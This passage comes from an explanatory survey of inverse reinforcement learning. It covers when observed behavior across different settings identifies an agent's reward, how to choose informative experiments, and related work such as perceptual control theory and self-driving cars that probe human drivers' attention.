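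Observers can rarely set an agent's patience. Rolland and colleagues imagine watching two experts with different discount factors, but the experts would have to want exactly the same things. With a single agent, an experimenter could instead give every step a fixed chance of ending the trial, with no further rewards. Later rewards would then count for less, as they do for an impatient agent.

### Assuming more and observing less

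Observers can also manage with fewer settings if they are willing to assume more about the reward. Suppose it depends only on where the agent is and not on what it does there. Any preference between two actions in the same state must then come from where they lead:

λ log π(a|s) − λ log π(b|s) = γ × (average of v after a − average of v after b)

The mouse's preference for lever b on the left is 0.9 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the right-hand chamber must be worth 1 more than the left. The first wiring is enough for the observer to work this out, but only because the assumption already rules out a liking for warm levers.

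Rolland and colleagues note that the condition for identifying a state-only reward in one environment is the same as their condition for two discount factors. This condition depends on whether the agent's actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

Cao and colleagues show that an observer can check this condition on a map when each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. Two states are *linked* if different actions from the same state lead to them, or if a chain of linked states connects them. The observer can identify a noisy agent's state-only reward if and only if all the states are linked.

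The woman's old map fails this test. At home she can stay or go to the park, so those two places are linked. But she can get to work only from the park, and the park leads only to work, so she never has a choice between work and anywhere else. The old map therefore can't separate the work-only and park-and-work accounts. The new street links all three places by letting her choose at home between staying, going to the park and going to work. If she chooses like Cao and colleagues' noisy agent and her rewards depend only on places, her neighbors could learn those rewards by watching her on the new map alone.

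A less drastic assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, so the observer has to find only the weights. Rolland and colleagues apply this to a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm has 20 possible levels of capital, 20 of productivity and 20 rates of investment, so an unrestricted reward function would contain 8,000 numbers. They compared two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuated. The rank was 552, far below the 799 required, because the firm can't influence its own productivity. Adding more environments would not remove this obstacle.

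They then assumed that the reward depends only on the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment. Two environments were then enough to recover the true weights exactly, with 1 for sales, 1 for capital and −1 for investment. No uncertainty about an added constant remained, because no combination of the three features is constant across all states and actions.

The features still have to vary separately in the settings the observer chooses. Larian and colleagues prove that what an environment reveals about the weights depends on how the features differ between the routes available there. If every street in a town is as quiet as it is shady, the streets people choose can't show whether they want the shade or the quiet. The observer could find out from a town with a shady, noisy street. But an observer who has left quiet off the list of features will attribute every choice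 in the first town to shade, and other towns laid out the same way will seem to confirm this.

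## What stays uncertain after many settings have been observed?

Even an observer who has listed the right features can watch an agent in several settings and still not know what it ultimately wants. Better settings can remove some of this doubt, but the rest remains however many settings the observer tries, unless the observer assumes something about the agent that can't be tested in any setting.

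### Settings that hardly differ

The rank test checks whether two settings determine the reward, but it assumes the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two settings can pass the test even when the opposite of the true reward fits the behavior in both almost perfectly.

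Their example has two states and two actions, like the mouse's cage. Suppose the mouse gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the right-hand chamber and doesn't care about the levers. In the first setting, the levers do nothing, and the mouse always has a 75 percent chance of being in the left-hand chamber at the next step. In the second setting, that chance is 25 percent, except that pressing lever a in the left-hand chamber raises it by a small amount β.

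For any β above zero, the rank is 3, as the test requires. But now imagine a mouse that loses 1 for every step on the right. In the first setting, both mice press the levers at random, since the levers make no difference. In the second, they behave differently only in the left-hand chamber, and only as far as β gives them a reason to. With a discount factor of 0.9 and λ at 1, the mice choose lever b there at these rates:

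| β | Mouse that likes the right-hand chamber | Mouse that dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 71% | 23% |

When β is 0.01, an observer needs about 200,000 presses to tell with 98 percent reliability whether the true rate is above or below 50 percent, but a few dozen are usually enough when β is 0.75.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour then use the opposite reward to choose actions in a third setting, where the actions matter much more. Those actions earn about 4.81 less than the best possible, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10.

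The first two settings look very different because the mouse spends most of its time on the left in one and on the right in the other. This difference doesn't help the observer, because it comes almost entirely from the cage rather than the mouse's choices. The observer needs settings in which the agent's actions have different effects.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with *principal angles*. In any one setting, some changes to the reward function leave behavior the same. In the two-chamber cage, ignoring added constants, the rewards that produce the same behavior lie on a single line through the true reward, and a second setting has its own line. With perfect data, the observer knows that the true reward is where the two lines cross. With imperfect data, the observer knows only that it is in a band around each line. The bands overlap in a small patch if the lines cross at a wide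 angle, but in a long strip if the lines are nearly parallel, and that strip may contain even the opposite of the true reward.

Suppose each band extends a distance e on either side of its line. The farthest point of the overlap is then e / sin(θ/2) from the crossing, where θ is the angle between the lines. This is 2e at 60 degrees and about 19e at 6 degrees.

With more states, the lines become spaces of many dimensions, and two such spaces have several angles between them. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. It is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in either setting. The second is the smallest angle that remains after setting aside the two directions that form the first. It measures how close the two settings come to leaving a meaningful difference undetected, and it is zero exactly when the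 rank test fails.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if a reward function nearly explains the behavior in both settings, the loss from acting on it in any other setting is at most an amount proportional to 1 / sin²(θ/2), where θ is the second angle. Reducing the angle from 60 to 6 degrees makes this upper bound about 91 times larger.

The guarantee is a worst case and may be far too pessimistic. For a noisy agent with λ at 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the formula includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. But simulations showed the same general pattern. An agent crossed a grid where the wind sometimes pushed it one extra square, north in one setting and east in the other. The researchers tried four wind strengths and between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each setting. Stronger wind made the second angle larger and brought the inferred reward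 closer to the true one. It also made the inferred reward work better under a south wind and on a windless grid where each control moved the agent in a new direction.

An observer can calculate the angle before watching the agent, because it depends only on the transition laws and discount factors. If the transition laws are estimates, the observer needs a margin for error. Rolland and colleagues provide one for the rank test, based on the matrix's second smallest singular value, which is zero when the rank is too low. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the settings are certain to pass if this value is more than 1.8 times the largest possible error in the transition matrices.

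### Things the agent cannot influence

Suppose the woman who walks to work loves sunshine, and gets a reward of 3 on every sunny day wherever she is. Her neighbors can't learn this from her choice of route. She can't change the weather, so the day is equally sunny whether she walks through the park, walks along the street or stays at home.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the environment contains an *exogenous* variable, no number of settings is enough to determine an unrestricted reward function, even up to a constant. They call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, and not on the agent's actions or anything else in the environment. The variable can still affect everything else, as rain can flood the park, and it can follow a different pattern in each setting.

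Adding 3 to the woman's reward on every sunny day would not change her choices. The value of each state would rise by 3 if today is sunny, plus the discounted bonuses she can expect on later sunny days. Those later bonuses depend on today's weather but not on what she does, so they raise the value of every action by the same amount. In a rainier town she would expect fewer bonuses, but they would still be the same for every action. The observer therefore cannot determine one constant in her reward for each kind of weather. If days are sunny, rainy or snowy, that makes three unknown constants instead of the usual one.

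The neighbors can still learn how the weather affects her preferences, but not how much she likes the sun itself. If she takes the park on sunny days and the street on rainy ones, she evidently likes the park more in the sun.

People care about many things they can't influence. A football fan may want his team to win more than he wants anything else that weekend, but watch the match from his sofa because nothing he does will affect the score. An observer could learn more by giving him some influence, perhaps by letting him contribute to the team's training budget.

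Another remedy is to assume more about the reward. Rolland and colleagues assumed that the investing firm cared only about sales, capital and investment. This ruled out the possibility that the firm values productivity, which it can't influence, for anything other than its effect on sales. The assumption is reasonable for a firm, but a similar one about the football fan would rule out what he wants most.

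The missing constants often don't matter for predicting behavior. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward function that fits the observed settings also leads to the best policy in a new setting exactly when watching the agent there would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where the wind direction changed at random and was part of the state. After four settings with different wind patterns, adding more settings did not narrow down the reward, which was still not fully determined. But a policy trained on the inferred reward was optimal under a wind pattern they had not used. The condition also held for the firm, even when its productivity fluctuated far more than in the two settings they had observed.

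The constants do matter to someone who can do things the agent can't. A friend choosing a holiday for the woman should find out how much she likes sunshine, but he couldn't learn this from years of watching her walk to work.

### Rewards for moves instead of places

The new street separated the work-only and park-and-work accounts only because the observer assumed that the reward of 5 belonged to work itself. If rewards instead belong to moves between places, giving the park a potential of 5 leaves the street worth 10, and no other route separates the accounts either.

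| What she does | Return if she wants only work | Return with a potential of 5 on the park |
|---|---|---|
| From home, takes the street | 10 | 10 |
| From home, walks through the park | 9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |
| From home, spends one extra step in the park | 8.1 | 4.5 − 0.45 + 4.05 = 8.1 |
| From home, goes to the park and stays forever | 0 | 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 |
| From the park, walks to work | 10 | 5 |
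| From the park, goes home and takes the street | 9 | −5 + 9 = 4 |

The returns differ only when she starts in the park, where each one is lower by exactly 5, so she makes the same choices. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping leaves the best choices unchanged in every environment, so adding a street or bus line could not make her choices differ between the two columns.

This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' proof that two settings can be enough. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, so it stays the same when the action leads somewhere else. A reward for moving from one place to another also depends on the destination, so with three places and two actions, the observer has to find 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers instead of 3 × 2 = 6.

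New settings can resolve a different ambiguity about moves. Suppose a bus takes the woman to the park or to the lake with equal probability. She may value each trip at 2, or the park trip at 4 and the lake trip at 0. Either way, the bus ride is worth 2 to her on average. If 80 percent of buses went to the park instead, the ride would still be worth 2 in the first case but 3.2 in the second. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in a setting the same way only if they differ by potential shaping, by a positive rescaling, or by a change that, like this one, leaves every action's average reward the same.

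It is debatable whether the two columns in the table describe different goals. If a goal is whatever explains someone's choices, the columns describe the same one. In both, the woman would skip the park if she could get to work sooner without it, so by the counterfactual test the park is only an instrumental step. Someone concerned with how she feels could argue that the goals differ, because in the second column she enjoys arriving in the park and dislikes leaving it. But these feelings cancel exactly, so her choices give no evidence of them, and her neighbors would have to ask her.

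A change in her patience, even a tiny one, could still reveal the feelings, because they cancel at only one discount factor. Skalse and Abate consider reward functions that fit an agent's behavior equally well at one discount factor. They prove that some of these functions are as far apart as possible at any other discount factor, however close to the first, as long as actions make some difference to where the agent goes. This happens because potentials can be any size. Suppose the park has a potential of 1,000 and the discount factor is 0.9. Entering the park then earns 900. At a discount factor of 0.91, it would have to earn 910 for the terms to cancel, so the woman acts as if entering the park carried a penalty of 10.

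### Agents who choose in an unknown way

All these results depend on the observer knowing how the agent turns what it wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill and biases, and the observer sees only the policy it produces.

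At least four combinations explain why the woman takes the new street:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To get to work | She picks the best action |
| To avoid work | She picks the worst action |
| Nothing | She would follow the same routine whatever she wanted |
| To perform each action that she in fact performs | She picks whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

Watching her on more maps doesn't help, because the observer can treat the map as part of the state, and each combination then fits everything she does on every map.

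The observer can't identify the right explanation just by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The second row is about as simple as the first, because its program needs only two extra minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. The last two rows are among the simplest explanations possible. Any explanation must contain enough information to work out the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy, and each of these two rows adds only a few lines of code to the policy.

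The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include the exact size of the effect and explain why it was larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this explanation is longer but do not prove it, and their results about simplicity hold only for what they call reasonable programming languages.

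Because of this ambiguity, anyone who tries to help the agent can do badly. Whatever the helper does, their loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the agent's behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* (assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well), which they can't learn from behavior. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these. The third premise of the argument about disappearing steps, that the agent chooses whatever it expects to like best, is one such assumption. Without it, the woman's neighbors could learn nothing about what she wants from her switch to the street. Asking her which of her choices are mistakes would help only partly, because people's judgments about their own values can change with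 the order of the questions.

Most observers have at least a rough idea of how people choose, and Skalse and Abate study how wrong that idea can be before it leads to false conclusions about the reward. If the observer assumes that the agent always picks a best action, that assumption must be exactly right. An observer who assumes a noisy agent, one that picks actions more often the better they are, has more room for error. This observer will still find the best policy for the observed setting if the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. But to rank all the policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is.

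Real people differ from these models in systematic ways. For example, Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically, giving extra weight to rewards they can have soon. Suppose a man gets 4 units of pleasure from eating a pastry and 6 units of regret the next day, and he counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. When he stands outside the bakery, the pastry is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to him, so he buys it. Before he leaves home, both the pleasure and the regret are in the future, so the pastry is worth (4 − 6) / 2 = −1. He therefore takes a detour to avoid the bakery if the inconvenience is less than 1 unit.

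An observer who assumes steady discounting would conclude from the first setting that he wants the pastry and from the second that he doesn't. The contradiction is a warning that the assumption is wrong. But some wrong assumptions never produce a contradiction. Someone who believed that the woman wants to avoid work and always picks the worst action for doing so would see behavior that fits this belief on every new map.

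Skalse and Abate also describe experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of how the agent chooses led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. Shah and colleagues tried to learn this kind of model from data, but found that doing so had serious practical difficulties.

### Agents with hidden beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) covers the reverse problem, in which an observer knows an AI system's goal but can't see its beliefs, and wants to predict what it will do in a new setting.

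In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It tries to maximize the number of patients who do well, and it has learned exactly how often each treatment works. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about cause and effect fit all the existing data but lead to opposite choices for the new patients:

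| Patients | Do well on treatment 0 | Do well on treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing patients, according to both sets of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| On the second drug, according to the first set | 20% | 80% |
| On the second drug, according to the second set | 80% | 40% |

This is possible because only 40 percent of the existing patients have good blood pressure. The data don't show what would happen to the other 60 percent if theirs improved.

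Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out a choice in the new setting. In this example, their test compares the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. Patients who have good blood pressure and do well on treatment 1 make up 40 percent of all patients. In the worst case, none of the 60 percent would do well on treatment 1, so its success rate would be 40 percent. The corresponding figure for treatment 0 is 20 percent, and in the best case all of the 60 percent would do well on it, so its success rate would be 80 percent. Since 40 is less than 80, the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The observer can't rule out treatment 1 either, because the worst case for treatment 0 is 20 percent and the best case for treatment 1 is 100 percent.

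The prediction would be easier if the new setting resembled the old one. Suppose 90 percent of the existing patients already had good blood pressure, and the share of patients who both had good blood pressure and did well was 80 percent on treatment 1 and 30 percent on treatment 0. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least 80 percent of the time in the new setting, and treatment 0 at most 40 percent. The observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

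Hidden beliefs also make it harder for an observer to infer goals. If the AI gives treatment 0 to patients on the second drug, it may not want them to do well, or it may hold the second set of beliefs. The observer can reduce this doubt by letting the AI learn what its actions do in the new setting before recording its choices, just as the neighbors can walk the woman down the new street.

### Steps that every available setting requires

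According to Armstrong and Mindermann, observers can resolve the ordinary ambiguity about a rational agent's rewards by watching the agent under every possible transition law. In practice, observers can arrange only some settings. If all of those settings require the same step, observers may never learn whether the agent wants the step for its own sake.

Suppose the woman moves to an island where she can reach work only by crossing a bridge, and work is always one step beyond it. She may value work at 10 and the bridge at 0, or work at 5 and the bridge at 4.5. If a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, crossing the bridge to work is worth 9 in both cases. Any number of new streets on her side of the bridge would change only how long she takes to reach it, which affects both accounts equally.

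Her neighbors can't remove the bridge from her route, but they could see whether she crosses it when her office is closed. They could also lengthen the walk from the bridge to work. If it takes three steps instead of one, the trip is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 to her if she wants only work, but 4.5 + 0.9³ × 5 ≈ 8.15 if she also likes the bridge. If staying at home is worth 8, she will make the trip only if she likes the bridge.

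Money is a harder case because it can be used to get so many other things. Suppose a woman saves most of her salary, and her friends want to know whether she values money for its own sake. If they guarantee her rent, she may keep saving for holidays, and if they pay for those too, she may save for her old age. They can't provide everything money could buy her. It would be easier to offer her money she can't use, such as extra pay in an account she can look at but never spend or give away. If she won't work for it, she probably wants money only for what it can do. If she does work for it, she may want the money itself, or she may like being able to tell people how much she has.

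Sometimes observers can't arrange any setting where they could tell whether a step is a final goal or only a means to one. The uncertainty then doesn't affect their predictions until someone finds a way to avoid the step, such as a ferry that takes the woman from home straight to work.

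## Which change to the setting reveals the most?

An observer who can arrange only a few settings should choose the ones where the remaining explanations predict different behavior. Suppose the woman's neighbors have eight equally likely explanations of what she wants. If the town opens a new street, four predict that she will take it and four predict that she will keep walking through the park. Whatever she does, the neighbors can rule out four. If the town instead puts a fountain in a far corner of the park, only one explanation predicts that she will go to see it. If she goes, the neighbors can rule out the other seven, but she probably won't, and then they can rule out only one.

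Amin and Singh apply the same reasoning when there are infinitely many possible reward functions. An agent's behavior in one environment limits its possible rewards to a region with one dimension for each state, and each further experiment can cut away part of that region. They choose experiments with a *greedy* rule, which accounts only for the next experiment. For each environment, they compute the smallest cut that any behavior by the agent could produce, then pick the environment where that cut is largest.

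Looking one experiment ahead works well because experiments have diminishing returns. An experiment rules out the reward functions that conflict with what the agent does. If earlier experiments have already ruled out some of those, the new one eliminates fewer.

At any point, there is a gap between the volume the greedy rule has cut away and the volume the best possible plan of 10 experiments would cut away. Carrying out that whole plan would close the gap. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of its 10 experiments would close at least a tenth of the gap by itself, so the greedy choice would too. After 46 greedy experiments, less than 1 percent of the original gap remains. In general, the greedy rule needs about n ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of what the best n experiments can guarantee, where V is the region's starting volume.

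This guarantee only compares the greedy rule with other ways of choosing from the same environments. If all of those environments require the same step, as on the island with one bridge, no rule for choosing among them can remove that step.

### The 10 by 10 maze

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on simulated agents in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The experimenter could build walls and saw what the agent would do from every square. They measured error as the largest mistake about any square's reward, averaged over 20 simulations.

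| How the experimenter chose mazes | Mazes observed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | Above 5 |
| Better of two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy rule | 25 | 0.27 |

For the single-maze result, Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes with ten versions of a standard method for picking one reward function from all those that fit the observed behavior. Even the best combination of maze and version was wrong by more than half the value of the best square.

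Most of the improvement came from using many mazes, however the experimenter chose them. But after 25 random mazes the error was still 0.97, about as large as the smaller rewards, so it was not possible to tell reliably which squares were worth 1 and which were worth nothing. Random selection also seemed to stop improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no new information. The greedy rule kept improving, although it compared only 10 randomly drawn mazes at each step.

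### Waiting to be corrected

Sometimes the learner can't choose the settings. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each task has its own known goal, such as parking a car in a tight space. The person also has standing preferences that the learner doesn't know, such as not boxing in the neighbors' cars. The learner proposes what to do, and the person demonstrates something better only if the proposal is bad enough to surprise them.

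Their learner keeps track of a region that contains the person's true preferences and acts on the preferences at its center. Each surprise shows that the true preferences lie on one side of a cut through the center, so the region shrinks. With d unknown rewards and a tolerance of ε, the learner makes at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, whatever tasks come up. For 10 unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,065.

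That limit may be far too high, but Amin and colleagues also prove that with any method, the number of mistakes in the worst case grows at least in proportion to d. In that case, each task tests only one reward, and the learner has an even chance of being wrong. With 10 rewards, it makes about five mistakes for each halving of its uncertainty.

A learner that can choose the tasks does much better. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, it can find every reward to within 0.1 from four demonstrations, no matter how many rewards there are. It does this by varying a bonus or penalty for staying in each place, much as Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter varied the odds of a gamble.

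A learner can also stop making mistakes without knowing what the person wants. If the same task comes up every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration, as a robot could retrace the woman's walk on the old map. But Amin and colleagues prove that a learner has found the person's preferences to within the tolerance if no possible task could lead it to make another mistake.

### Looking for the setting where the current guess would do worst

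*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) chooses settings by how much reward the learner could lose because of its uncertainty. It measures this with *Bayesian regret*, which compares a policy's reward with that of the best policy for each reward function the learner still considers possible, and averages the shortfall. For each environment, the method finds the policy with the lowest regret. The person is then asked to demonstrate in the environment where this lowest regret is highest.

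Suppose the neighbors must plan the woman's route and think the work-only and park-and-work accounts are equally likely. On the old map, the same walk is best under both accounts, so the regret is 0. On the new map, sending her by the street loses nothing if she wants only work, but 9 − 5 = 4 if she also likes the park, for an average of 2. Sending her through the park loses 10 − 9 = 1 if she wants only work and nothing if she also likes the park, for an average of 0.5. The lowest average regret is therefore 0.5 on the new map, compared with 0 on the old one, so the neighbors should watch her on the new map.

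The rule doesn't use demonstrations to resolve differences between reward functions that would never affect a decision in the available environments. If the regret reaches zero in all of them, acting on the average of the remaining reward functions is optimal in each environment, even if the learner hasn't identified the right one.

Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the rule with a maze that has three goal squares worth 1 and some lava squares worth −1. The person always goes to the nearest goal, so watching them in the same maze again reveals nothing about the other two. By adding and moving obstacles, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds, with two demonstrations in each. It did not find all the goals after three rounds in the original maze or in random mazes, some of which had no route to any goal.

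The experimenters also tested a version of the method on a larger maze and three simulated robots. The learner saw 50 demonstrations in total, and they tested the inferred reward in 10 environments the learner had not seen. They varied the maze by adding walls, and the robots' environments by changing gravity or the robots' bodies. A score of 0 means performance equal to acting at random, and 100 means performance equal to the expert's.

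| Task | Settings chosen by regret | Random settings | One setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several settings clearly helped with all three robots. Choosing those settings by regret helped further in the maze and with Swimmer. With the other two robots, random settings did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

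In Swimmer, a program that only copied the expert's actions scored 130, far more than any method that tried to infer the reward. The same movements evidently worked well in all the Swimmer environments, so the program could score well without inferring their purpose.

### Trying everything once before choosing

Villin and colleagues give a guarantee on how quickly a learner improves when it chooses its own settings. They assume a noisy agent whose randomness the learner knows, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

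One measure of the information in a setting is how much the agent's behavior there would change if its reward changed slightly. If changing some part of the reward would not change the behavior at all, no number of demonstrations in that setting can reveal that part. A setting is worth choosing if it reveals a lot about a part of the reward that the learner still knows little about.

For example, suppose the neighbors want to know how much the woman likes the park and how much she likes shade, and each setting provides separate information about the two. They already have 100 units of information about the park and 4 about shade.

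| Setting | Adds about the park | Adds about shade | Largest gain relative to what they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10/100 = 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Setting A provides more information in total, but the neighbors should choose setting B, because they know so little about shade. (Villin and colleagues' experiments used a closely related measure that takes all the ratios into account, not only the largest.)

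Villin and colleagues prove that if the learner acted on its current estimate, its loss in a setting would be at most about the same ratio times a measure of its overall uncertainty. The setting with the most left to reveal is therefore also where the learner has the weakest guarantee, so this rule and the regret rule have similar aims.

How much a setting reveals depends on the reward, which the learner is still trying to find. A woman who hates shade and one who loves it may respond very differently to the same new street. A learner whose first estimate of the reward is badly wrong may therefore misjudge which settings are informative. To address this, Villin and colleagues begin with a warm-up in which the learner cycles through all the settings until its estimate is reliable. After that, it always chooses the setting with the largest estimated gain.

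Villin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the learner's worst loss in any of the available settings. If each round has a fixed number of demonstrations and the warm-up takes up no more than half the rounds, this bound is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding settings lengthens the warm-up but does not slow the learner down afterward, because each demonstration also reduces the gain from every other setting that would have revealed the same thing. By contrast, if only one setting in 100 is informative, a learner that keeps cycling through all of them spends 99 percent of its time on the others.

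The guarantee also covers settings outside the available set, but with an extra error for anything about the reward that none of the available settings reveals. Only a different set of settings can reduce that error, no matter how many demonstrations are added.

In simulations with 10 settings, choosing the settings helped most when some were much more informative than others. Villin and colleagues gave each learner 100 demonstrations and tested it in 1,000 new settings. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

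| How the learner chose | All settings differ by similar amounts | Some settings differ much more than others |
|---|---|---|
| By information, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| By information, after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| By regret (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each setting in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One setting throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When all the settings differed by similar amounts, the learner that chose settings for the information they would provide used them about equally often, so it gained little over taking them in turn.

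In another test, the learner chose from 100 random mazes. Without a warm-up, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100, but the guarantee does not cover this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Nobody can calculate exactly how long the warm-up has to be, because that depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the demonstrations, which they suspect was longer than necessary.

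The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, a noisy agent wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. Kleine Buening and colleagues considered unsolvable mazes useless and designed their rule to avoid them. Whether these mazes are useful depends on how the agent behaves when its actions make no difference. A perfect maximizer with no preference might do anything, so its behavior would reveal little. A real person who found every route blocked might go home rather than wander at random.

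All these rules also require the learner to predict how the agent would behave in a setting before trying it, which takes a lot of computation for large problems. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for the simulated robots, the number of policies to calculate grows with the square of the number of rounds. Villin and colleagues reuse policies they have already calculated, but they have tested their method only on small, finite environments.

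### Disturbing what the agent may be trying to keep steady

William Powers developed a simpler test that requires no reward function. It belongs to perceptual control theory, which holds that people and animals act to keep certain things they perceive, called *controlled variables*, at the values they want. To find a controlled variable, an observer guesses what it might be, disturbs it and sees whether the agent cancels out the disturbance.

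Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, explains the steps with the example of a beaver building a dam. To test whether the beaver is trying to silence the sound of running water, an experimenter can play that sound through a loudspeaker near the dam. The noise may be a controlled variable if the beaver piles material around the speaker until it can no longer hear the water, but not if the beaver does nothing and the noise stays loud. The experimenter then tries other disturbances until it is clear that the beaver resists all of them. According to Marken, nobody had yet carried out the full test on dam building, although observations suggested that beavers may control the noise.

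*The Nature of Robots* (Powers, 1979) describes an experiment in which a person secretly chooses one of three cursors on a screen and holds it still for about a minute. A computer pushes each cursor from side to side in a different pattern, and one handle moves all three at once. If the computer pushes the chosen cursor 5 units to the right, the person has to move the handle far enough to push it 5 units back. The handle's movements therefore mirror the computer's pushes on that cursor, with a typical correlation of 0.995 in size. The correlation between the handle and the chosen cursor itself is only about 0.1, because that cursor hardly moves.

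An observer should look for something that varies much less than it would if the person were ignoring it. Looking for whatever changes along with the person's actions would miss the one thing the person cares about, because those actions hold it steady. Suppose the disturbance to a cursor and the movements of the handle each have a variance of 100. If they are unrelated, the cursor's variance should be about 200. If it is close to 0, the person is probably holding that cursor still.

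*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar program in which a ball drifts sideways, changes shape and tilts. The person uses a single slider to keep the ball's position, shape or tilt steady, and the program almost always identifies which one.

People who only watch such a task do much worse. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two pens pulling on opposite ends of a knotted rubber band. One person moved a pen around, and the other moved the second pen to keep the knot over a dot. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked out what the second person was trying to do. Many thought the person was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online version, 13 percent of the 203 people new to the demonstration got it right.

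In a third study, Willett and colleagues told some viewers to watch the knot and others to watch the pen. Only 5 of the 40 told to watch the knot gave the right answer, compared with 4 of the 39 told to watch the pen. The first pen disturbed the knot throughout the video, so the viewers had all the variation they needed. But to answer correctly, they also had to notice how little the knot moved while both pens were pulling on it.

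Powers's test can't show by itself whether a controlled variable is a final goal. In the cursor experiment, the person holds the cursor still because the experimenter asked them to. In an example from Powers and colleagues, a man presses a button to ring a doorbell, and he may be ringing it so that Aunt Mary will open the door. If someone disconnects the bell and he knocks instead, ringing was probably only a means of getting someone to the door. If Aunt Mary then opens the door and he hands her a leaflet and leaves, seeing her was probably not his final goal either.

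### Testing people who have not agreed to it

A driver who wants to change lanes may edge toward the next lane to see whether the car there makes room. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) programmed a simulated self-driving car to plan such actions to find out whether a human driver was attentive or distracted. The car could nudge into the driver's lane, brake in front of the driver or inch into an intersection.

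The car chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to reduce its uncertainty, measured as entropy. If it assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted, its uncertainty is 1 bit. A reaction that raises the probability of one of these to 90 percent reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. The car adds this gain to a score for driving well, which includes avoiding collisions, so it weighs information against safe driving.

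Eight people aged 21 to 26 tried this in a driving simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car estimated their attention more accurately when it probed them than when it only observed them. When probed, attentive drivers slowed down or kept their distance, while distracted drivers reacted less. Without probing, attentive and distracted driving were much more alike.

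Inferring goals from these reactions would be harder. Sadigh and colleagues represented a distracted driver as someone who puts less weight on avoiding collisions. But a driver who fails to brake may care a lot about avoiding them and not have seen the autonomous car. To tell the difference, the autonomous car would have to make sure the driver had noticed it, perhaps by sounding its horn first.

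The study also shows why the most informative test can be the most dangerous. Braking in front of someone reveals whether they are distracted because a distracted driver may not slow down, which could cause a crash. The simulated car reduced the danger by backing off when the driver seemed distracted. Sadigh and colleagues say that exploring safely will be crucial, and that they don't yet have a good way to decide how much driving performance to give up for information.

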